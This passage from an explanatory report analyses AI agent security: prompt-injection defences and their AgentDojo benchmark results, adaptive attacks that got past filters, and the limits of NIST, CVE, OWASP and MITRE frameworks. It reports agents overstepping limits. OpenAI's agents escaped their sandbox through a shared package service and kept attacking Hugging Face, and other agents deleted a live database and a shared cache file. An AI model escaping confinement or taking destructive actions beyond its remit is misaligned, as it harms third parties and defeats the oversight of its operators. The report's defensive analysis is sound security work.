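If the quarantined model had also received the price file, though, text on the page could have led it to copy the file into its answer. A free-text answer is also riskier than a number. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send as if nothing were wrong.

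CaMeL, another design from 2025, is stricter. Its planning model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any outside data. A separate interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues see an advantage in writing the plan as code, because engineers can analyse it with established methods before it runs. This analysis is difficult because CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features prevent strong guarantees, and recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

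A plan fixed in advance can't depend on what the tools return. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever is on her to-do list, CaMeL can't write the program without reading the list. FIDES can let the planning model read the list, but the context then becomes untrusted. For simpler decisions, FIDES can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can influence the answer, but it carries only one bit, so it can't contain a new instruction.

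FIDES began as a research design, and in May 2026 Microsoft (2026) added it as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team without such software can still apply two simple design rules. One is to avoid combining the three abilities that Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Together, they let an attacker steal data through an agent. Ana's request needs all three. If the company removes any one of them, the attack fails. For instance, if the assistant can only draft emails, instructions on the page can't get the file to Carla unless a person sends the draft.

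Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published that October, extends the third ability to include changing anything, such as a database or a bank balance. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three abilities in one session, and a person should supervise it if a task needs all three.

Both rules are much coarser than labels. An email assistant has all three abilities by nature, because it reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. An agent with only two of the abilities can also be unsafe. An agent that reads untrusted pages and can edit a public website could deface it without access to private data. An agent that reads no untrusted content could still tell Ben's team about the manager's medical leave. The rules help identify the most dangerous designs early, but they don't replace a policy.

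### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. In 2025, Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with FIDES, using GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
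|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Both protected agents stopped every attack, but they also failed many legitimate tasks, many of them by design. Banking tasks often require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill, and a policy against acting on untrusted data has to block those tasks.

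The zeros are also partly due to how the researchers set up the test. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a real administrator doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. They also excluded some successes that AgentDojo had counted, including attacks that only changed the wording of a message. Those exclusions are fair for a test of hijacking, but a user might still care about altered wording.

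Kolluri and colleagues, also largely at Microsoft, object that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of flow control. In practice, companies have a person approve each payment an ordinary agent makes. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without any approvals. Using the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and their own design, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia improves on FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan the policies allow.

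Flow control has large drawbacks compared with letting an agent act without restriction, but it saves work compared with having the agent ask permission for every important action. The comparison with asking permission is fairer for payments, while the comparison with unrestricted action is fairer for agents that companies already allow to act alone.

In the newest AgentDojo results, flow control still reduces the number of tasks agents complete. *SPA* (August 2026) tested an agent design that plans before it acts. Without flow control, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks, and attackers succeeded in 4 of 949 runs. Adding flow control prevented those four attacks but cut completion to 29.0%, mostly because plans passed untrusted data to tools that required trusted data. For an agent that moves money, preventing four attacks may be worth losing nearly half the completed work, but for many other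 agents it probably isn't.

*APPA* (July 2026) helps an agent recover after the policy blocks a call. In one set of tests on newer benchmarks, it completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for a version of FIDES. Part of the gap arose because the policies used for FIDES didn't express some of the rules in one benchmark, such as exactly who should receive a message.

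### Harder tasks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo may overstate the performance of designs that fix their plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and also contain helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. Almost all of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL was among those that lost a great deal of usefulness, because its design requires a complete program in advance, and it can't write one for a task that changes along the way.

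AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to keep rewriting attacks according to whether they succeeded. It looked closely at five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, and the rewritten attacks got past four of them. One of the four was PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed.

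The exception was Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can call instead of trying to recognise hostile text. This supports the case for enforcement outside the model. But Progent was one of the defences that became much less useful in AgentDyn, because it's difficult to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action. The open-ended requests that save users the most work are therefore also the hardest to protect.

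### Turning a request into a policy

All these designs need a policy, and for tasks like the GitLab comment, someone or something has to write it after the request arrives. Existing systems strictly enforce a formal policy once they have one, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that those that derive it from ordinary language typically rely on a model whose output nobody checks.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant not to share sensitive figures with suppliers. A reference monitor can't enforce this until it has lists of the sensitive figures and the suppliers. The paper calls this problem grounding. Enforcement would also require proof that the formal rule agrees with Ana's sentence about every possible action. No program can prove this in general because her sentence is ambiguous. A model would probably have to judge whether the two match. As a fallback, the paper proposes a translator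 with a known limit on how far its rules can differ from the request, but nobody has built one.

A system can therefore strictly enforce the wrong rule. A company can partly address this by writing its most important prohibitions by hand, such as never changing live data during a freeze, and letting a model only narrow the agent's permissions further for each task. A mistake by the model might then block useful work or leave the agent with more access than the task needs, but it couldn't lift the company's prohibitions.

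### Clicks and meaning

A monitor can enforce a policy only if it can identify what an agent is doing, so the browser sandbox ceLLMate checks web requests instead of clicks. A site's developers describe what its requests mean, and the sandbox uses these descriptions to apply the policy. This works best for sites whose developers cooperate, and it wouldn't help with a desktop program that sends no web requests. Christodorescu and colleagues also list writing such policies automatically as an open problem.

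Tran and colleagues propose addressing oversharing with an approved recipient by placing a checkpoint beside each agent. The checkpoint would apply fixed rules where these are sufficient and otherwise assess the context. It could then allow the message, redact it, refuse it or ask the user. This would cover more kinds of harm, but where a model assesses the context, an attacker might again influence the judgement.

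### Approval prompts that people don't read

When the policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, most designs ask a person. The programming agent GitHub Copilot, for example, reads files by itself in the editor Visual Studio Code but asks before taking other actions. NIST warned that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and that some avoid the prompts altogether. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had switched off approval for the relevant tool or turned on a mode that runs most actions automatically.

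Kolluri and colleagues try to make prompts rare enough that people will read them. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring an action that the policy doesn't allow in an untrusted context. Approving the actions one by one takes ten prompts. With Prudentia, the user can instead endorse the email, declaring it trustworthy, and the agent then does all ten jobs after one prompt. On AgentDojo, using the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

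Fewer prompts help only if people answer them correctly, and the researchers assumed that a person would stop every attack. Wrongly endorsing an email is also more harmful than wrongly approving a single action, because it lets the sender direct all the steps that follow.

The best result comes from WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for any approvals. Attackers hijacked an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read a stranger's text to decide what to do. For tasks this simple, established engineering can give nearly complete protection with little inconvenience to the user.

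### Would a robust model be enough?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers the objection that developers can make models so resistant to attack that outside controls aren't worth adding. It argues that a model has to infer what it may do from ambiguous language, whereas a policy sets explicit limits. It adds that a model can behave differently from one run to the next, and that an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

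The point about attackers is convincing when they can keep trying, because even a very low failure rate adds up over hundreds of attempts. The point about ambiguity is weaker, because the policy may come from the same ambiguous request. But a person can at least read and correct an explicit policy before the agent acts.

These replies show that a robust model alone isn't enough for high-stakes work, but the results for *SPA* suggest that many agents don't need the strictest outside controls. Robust models also help where a policy can't, for example by treating a false price as suspect or leaving a colleague's illness out of a message. The paper accepts this and favours using robust models and outside controls together. It cites Claude Code, which combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

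### Will capable models defeat the controls?

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The paper replies that their confinement had violated the established principles. The agents couldn't connect to the internet directly, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests for them, which broke complete mediation. The service also stored data that several agents could change, so supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages through it. And it gave them far more network access than downloading packages required.

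This account identifies faults that engineers can fix, and one failed sandbox doesn't prove that all sandboxes will fail. But it has the same weakness as the table of eleven attacks. After any escape, somebody can name a principle the designers failed to apply, so the explanation would fit whether or not containment is achievable in practice. Better evidence that it is achievable would be a system that capable agents had tried hard to escape from for a long time without success.

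The paper also argues that explicit controls can improve steadily, because removing a permission never allows an action that the policy used to forbid. That holds only if the enforcement software has no flaws, which the objection disputes. The argument is therefore stronger for small enforcement programs that engineers can check thoroughly than for large shared services like the one OpenAI's agents exploited. An agent that needs only one folder and one website can run behind such a small program. A general assistant that uses a browser, a shell and dozens of company systems depends on much more software, and a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in it.

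## What do existing security frameworks cover, and what do they miss?

Companies rarely design their security controls from scratch. Most start from published frameworks, nearly all of which are older than AI agents. Five come up repeatedly in the debate about agents:

- NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, from which an organisation selects the ones that suit a system.
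- The NIST Cybersecurity Framework describes the outcomes a whole security programme should achieve, from identifying risks to recovering from attacks.
- NIST SP 800-61 explains how to prepare for security incidents, respond to them and learn from them.
- NIST SP 800-207 describes zero-trust architecture, in which systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the company's network.
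- The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly reported software flaw its own number, so that makers, customers and researchers can refer to the same one.

All five frameworks are useful for agents, which, like any other program, need protected credentials, narrow permissions and software updates. They work less well when an agent causes harm with access it was supposed to have, or when the weakness is in a model's behaviour rather than in code.

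### Incidents without an intruder

American federal law defines a security incident partly as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". NIST's SP 800-61 uses this definition. Anthropic told NIST that the definition doesn't fit cases where an agent causes harm while acting within its permissions.

One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that misreads a request to delete emails. Suppose a user wants to delete the emails a colleague sent last month but words the request loosely, so the agent deletes everything from last month and everything the colleague ever sent. If 400 emails arrived last month, 900 came from the colleague and 30 fit both descriptions, the agent deletes 1,270 emails instead of 30. In another example, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.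 Both agents arguably had lawful authority, because the user had granted the access they used.

Anthropic found the same gap in other NIST documents. All seven sample incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker". NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes failures that come from design flaws, and its guidelines on misuse exclude accidental harm. A 2024 draft of its guidance on generative AI listed misaligned or badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version dropped that risk. Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft also told NIST that its definition of an incident doesn't fit an authorised agent.

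The objection is sound but slightly overstated. Anthropic doesn't discuss another part of the legal definition, which covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. If a company's policy bars the agent from sending messages, the calendar trick would probably meet the definition. Deleting the emails still wouldn't, since users may delete their own mail. An employee who misread the same request would raise the same difficulty, so the gap partly predates AI agents. Companies have mostly been able to leave such mistakes to managers, who can ask the employee what happened and expect them to remember.

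American agencies have since narrowed the gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. This definition is broader than the older one because the policies can be implicit. OpenAI's agents clearly caused a control incident when they broke into Hugging Face. The deletion from the shared build cache might also count, if responders agreed that it was significant and that everyone should have known not to delete another team's file.

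The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, most of them built on the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61. One differs noticeably from ordinary recovery because a company removes the intruder after a break-in, but usually wants to restart the system that caused the harm after a control incident. The agencies want the company to verify and strengthen the containment before restarting the system.

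The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that use such agents. Responders may struggle to apply the definition of a control incident. If an agent leaks a file because of a hidden instruction in an email, the leak isn't a control incident, but an identical leak with no such instruction could be one. Early in an investigation, nobody may know whether there was a hidden instruction.

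Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of the playbook's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still depend on the agent's operator to follow it.

### Reporting a weakness that nobody can patch

A CVE record typically names a product, the affected versions and the flaw, and often links to a fix. This format worked for EchoLeak, the Claude Code leak and the Semantic Kernel vulnerabilities, because each involved a conventional flaw that the maker could repair. CVE records can also cover flaws without a patch, such as those in products their makers no longer support.

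A useful record is harder to write for a model's tendency to obey hostile text. Suppose a particular email hijacks an assistant in 1% of attempts. That rate may depend on the model, the scaffolding, the tools and the rest of the context window, so the record would have to describe all of these. It would also need the success rate and the number of attempts, since almost any agent could be called "vulnerable".

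Confirming a fix is also difficult. If the developer retrains the model and the email then fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and even that would be weak evidence that a reworded email would fail. Some conventional bugs also appear only occasionally, for instance when two parts of a program act in the wrong order, but once a developer finds the missing safeguard, they can work out from the code why the bug won't return.

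Researchers may also have trouble getting a report accepted, as happened with the first report of planted ChatGPT memories. Wallsten and Lam write that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for shared resources, including a CVE-like database for AI. Such a database could help customers compare products and recognise attacks, but it would be less useful for the daily routine that CVE supports, in which a security team looks up the flaw, installs the update and closes the ticket.

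### What the logs leave out

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Conventional controls deal with this well. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

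Ordinary logs, even intact ones, often don't show what led an agent to act. Saving everything the model read would help, but the agencies warn that such logs become very large, repetitive and loosely structured. Some actions may still be missing from them, because agents can start other agents that the operator doesn't see, and tools can act outside the monitored system.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Hayum and colleagues consider this record critical for noticing that an agent has gone wrong. It is the closest thing to an explanation most responders will have, although it doesn't always reflect what produced the model's answer.

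When several agents share a task, each record may look reasonable by itself. For such cases the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a safety engineering method that examines how the parts of a system interacted instead of looking for one broken part. In the build cache case, investigators could ask why the agent had no way to see who was using a file, and why nothing delayed the deletion. They could fix both problems without learning exactly why the model chose that file.

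### Are agents really so different from other software?

These gaps in incident and vulnerability reporting have common causes, which Hayum and colleagues summarise in a comparison of agents with traditional software:

| | Traditional software | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Explicit logic gives predictable results, which developers can test exhaustively | Billions of parameters give results that vary, with limits nobody can see directly |
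| Traceability | Engineers can trace behaviour to particular lines of code | No cause-and-effect chain is open to direct inspection |
| Detection | Failures usually leave discrete evidence | Failures may look like legitimate output |
| Patching | Developers can repair a flaw precisely and confirm the repair by testing | Retraining may not remove a flaw, and success is hard to confirm |

The column on traditional software is too flattering, and some of the contrasts are stronger than others.

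Developers can't test most software exhaustively. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take around 10²² years. Programs that handle many tasks at once can also give different results for the same input. But developers of conventional software can at least write down the rules it should follow, and have mathematically proved that some small programs follow them. Nobody can write down the correct response to every email an AI assistant might read. This difference comes as much from the job as from the model, since a conventional spam filter has no complete specification either.

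Tracing a fault in ordinary software can also take months, especially when the fault involves several machines and disappears as soon as engineers try to observe it. But once they find it, they can identify the code responsible. With an agent, investigators can sometimes trace an action to something the agent read. If an agent leaked a file after reading a suspect email, for example, they could restore the saved context and run the task 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent leaks the file in 40 runs with the email and in none without it, the email is almost certainly part of the cause. This test doesn't show what happened inside the model, but it may be enough to decide whom to block. It works only if the organisation saved the context and the provider still offers the same model.

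The contrast in detection is the weakest of the four, because conventional software can also produce wrong output that looks plausible. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls reported by its accounting software, Horizon. The false figures looked like any others, and it took years to establish that the software was unreliable. Agents may produce more errors of this kind, since they write fluent explanations for their mistakes.

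The difference in patching is the most convincing of the four. Conventional patches sometimes fail, but developers can fix them. In 2021 the first fix for Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, was incomplete, but the developers could see what it had missed and released another within days. A developer who retrains a model changes many behaviours at once and can check only a sample of them. This difference also does the most to undermine a security team's usual procedures, because so many of them end with installing an update.

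### OWASP's ten agent risks

Several organisations have written security guidance for agents. The best-known list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) link six of the ten entries to named incidents, including EchoLeak and the Replit deletion.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) claims that every entry on the list represents "a fundamentally different threat model than traditional software security". The table tests that claim with the three questions about cause, control and incident response. Its examples come from slides by the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*.

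| Entry | Example | Reduces? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An email makes Copilot send earlier messages to an attacker | Not | There may be no faulty code to fix, and outside controls only limit the damage |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent asked to "clean old items" deletes valid records and emails the data out | Partly | Narrow permissions help, but the agent may need each of the tools for its work |
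| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful GitHub token leaks to a lower-privilege agent, which an attacker then directs | Fully | Separate credentials, narrow scopes and revocation work as usual |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A GitHub tool returns text that suggests harmful next steps | Partly | Signatures and fixed versions protect code, but a tool's output also enters the context window |
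| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent Auto-GPT runs a script from a web page, which escapes its container | Fully | Engineers already isolate code they don't trust, and isolation doesn't depend on who wrote it |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted text changes how Gemini behaves weeks later | Partly | Restoring an earlier copy works, but scanning misses plausible falsehoods |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A fake agent joins a group by copying a real agent's description | Fully | Mutual authentication and signed messages expose the impostor |
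| 8. Cascading failures | One false alert leads a chain of defensive agents to shut down a network | Partly | Automatic cut-offs can stop the chain, but no filter reliably catches a plausible false message |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | An agent says a fraudulent payment has passed its checks | Partly | Staff can check a payment against independent records, but not every recommendation |
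| 10. Rogue agents | Replit's agent deletes a live database | Not | No established procedure corrects a model's harmful tendencies |

TechRepublic's claim is therefore wrong for three entries, and the opposite claim, that all agent risks are conventional, is wrong for at least two. Counting entries doesn't measure how much of the danger is conventional, because some entries may cause far more harm than others.

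A few of the classifications are debatable. The Auto-GPT attack started with hostile text on a web page, so it also belongs under goal hijack. The table rates code execution as fully reducible because a properly isolated container would have stopped the script from reaching the host computer, whatever led the agent to run it. Cascading failures are familiar from conventional systems too. Hayum and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, in which the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of trading algorithms. Exchanges responded with automatic halts for individual shares. Agents can use similar halts, but it is harder to tell when to trigger them, because messages between agents usually don't have a normal numerical range as share prices do.

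The supply-chain entry reduces only partly to conventional security because, as Anthropic describes, a compromised tool can put text straight into the model's context as well as run harmful code. If someone else hosts the tool, they can change it after the customer has approved it. A locally installed tool is safer because the customer can pin the version and inspect it.

The Replit deletion, OWASP's example of a rogue agent, is poorly chosen. It reduces fully to conventional security because the agent's account had access it didn't need. OpenAI's agents, which kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that didn't exist, are a better example.

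The list also mixes causes with consequences. Goal hijack is a cause, while code execution is something a hijacked agent might do, so a security team could file one attack under several entries. The list is a good reminder of what to consider when designing an agent, but less suitable for counting incidents or choosing a remedy.

One of OWASP's ideas does go beyond the older frameworks. TechRepublic reports that the group recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay suppliers under least privilege, but least agency might still require it to propose each payment and wait for approval.

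### MITRE ATLAS and the six agencies' guidance

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, modelled on the ATT&CK catalogue for conventional attacks. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommended ATLAS for assessing threats to agents, but warned that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models focus on the models, so they may miss attacks that are unique to agents. MITRE updates ATLAS, so the gap may have narrowed since. But because ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, an agent that causes harm without an attacker does not fit naturally into it.

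The agencies' own guidance is broader. It groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, and includes harm that occurs without an attacker. CISA's (2026) notice announcing the guidance lists emergent behaviours and accountability gaps among the new risks.

Many of the recommendations are specific and practical, such as issuing credentials that expire when a job is complete. Others set goals that nobody yet knows how to reach. The agencies tell developers to validate context so that the system "correctly interprets intent before execution", but they don't explain how, and no established method can guarantee it. They also recommend having agents prove cryptographically that they run unmodified code, a test that a hijacked agent would still pass. An organisation that used the guidance as a checklist could therefore complete every item and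 still not know how secure its agent was. The agencies acknowledge that the limits of current evaluations make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

This is probably why they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They evidently don't think existing frameworks make agents safe enough for sensitive work. Many companies have gone beyond this advice, including the insurers whose agents decide claims.

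### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST's August 2025 concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), calls AI's risks "distinct from traditional software" but proposes to address them with familiar controls.

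NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. By late October 2026, more than a year after the concept paper, it had not published a draft of either. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which includes systems for business forecasts. NIST had renamed the project that month, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

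The finished overlays may still leave gaps, because the project focuses on protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those goals cover a stolen file or a deleted database, but they don't clearly cover an agent that deduces salaries from documents it is allowed to read. This is one reason Anthropic objected to the incident definition.

### What the filings to NIST asked for

NIST received more than 80 substantive responses when it asked for advice on agent security in early 2026. According to Wallsten and Lam, the most common request was to extend the existing frameworks instead of building a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade association USTelecom and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all took this position. But respondents also described agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots, because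 agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many actions at machine speed.

NIST's questions may have encouraged the second view. NIST said it wanted information about novel risks, and its first question was about threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", so respondents who saw no such threats had little to write about. But NIST also asked whether any existing practices might be inappropriate for agents, so respondents who found the old frameworks unsuitable could say so.

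The two views are consistent if a framework is mainly a way of organising work. A company needs to detect incidents and recover from them whether a thief or its own agent caused the damage, so the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework still apply. NIST can add to SP 800-53 because it is a catalogue. Microsoft combines the two views. It wants NIST to keep the existing frameworks but change a definition that excludes an important kind of harm.

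The views conflict if "extend" means that the old controls will work as well as before once they are relabelled. An overlay can only tell people which controls to use. NIST could add a control requiring agents to keep instructions separate from data, but no company could currently comply with it fully, because nobody has invented a way to do so.

Wallsten and Lam report that respondents widely regarded indirect prompt injection as the greatest threat and considered defences inside the model insufficient. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

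Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, that means between one failure a day and one every 100 days. There is no agreed way to measure agents' reliability or security, so a buyer can't easily tell which of these rates a product achieves. Several respondents therefore asked for common tests, which none of the five general frameworks provides.

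Consensys' filing, *AI agents are handling real money* (2026), comes closer to the view that agents are ordinary software. It describes them as "software with delegated authority" and identifies abuse of that authority as the key risk. Consensys makes the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, and the description suits an agent that can spend money, because limits on amounts and recipients prevent much of the harm. The description fits less well for an assistant that writes to colleagues, because it can reveal someone's medical absence without exceeding its authority.

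### Commercial interests in the standard

Many respondents recommended what they sell. Okta, an identity company, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents that relies on them. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposed an operations centre that watches agents and isolates suspicious ones. Their advice may be right, since companies tend to build products for problems they believe in, but it is weak evidence about which controls matter most.

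AI developers have interests too. Anthropic warned NIST against prescriptive rules and suggested that it focus on terminology, measurement and model tests, arguing that the right controls for finished products vary too much to standardise easily. The argument is reasonable, but following the advice would also leave Anthropic free to design its own products. In the same filing, Anthropic says that the harness (its word for scaffolding) and the surrounding environment determine how much damage a failure can do. Customers could therefore benefit from common standards for those parts, which Anthropic would prefer NIST to approach cautiously.

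Large companies may also prefer to extend existing frameworks out of self-interest, because they already have staff and products that follow SP 800-53 and a separate framework would cost them more. But CSET supported the same approach and has no such products, so commercial interest isn't the only explanation.

Wallsten and Lam see a risk that NIST's choice of technical design, particularly for agent identity, will give one company a lasting advantage. They don't think any company can dominate the process now, because respondents work on so many different parts of agent systems. ACT, which represents app developers, was the only respondent to warn directly that guidance designed for the largest companies could shut out small ones.

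NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use it as a measure of reasonable care, and they expect government buyers and insurers to require it. A company whose agent causes harm may then have to show that it followed the guidance, even in areas where no reliable control exists.
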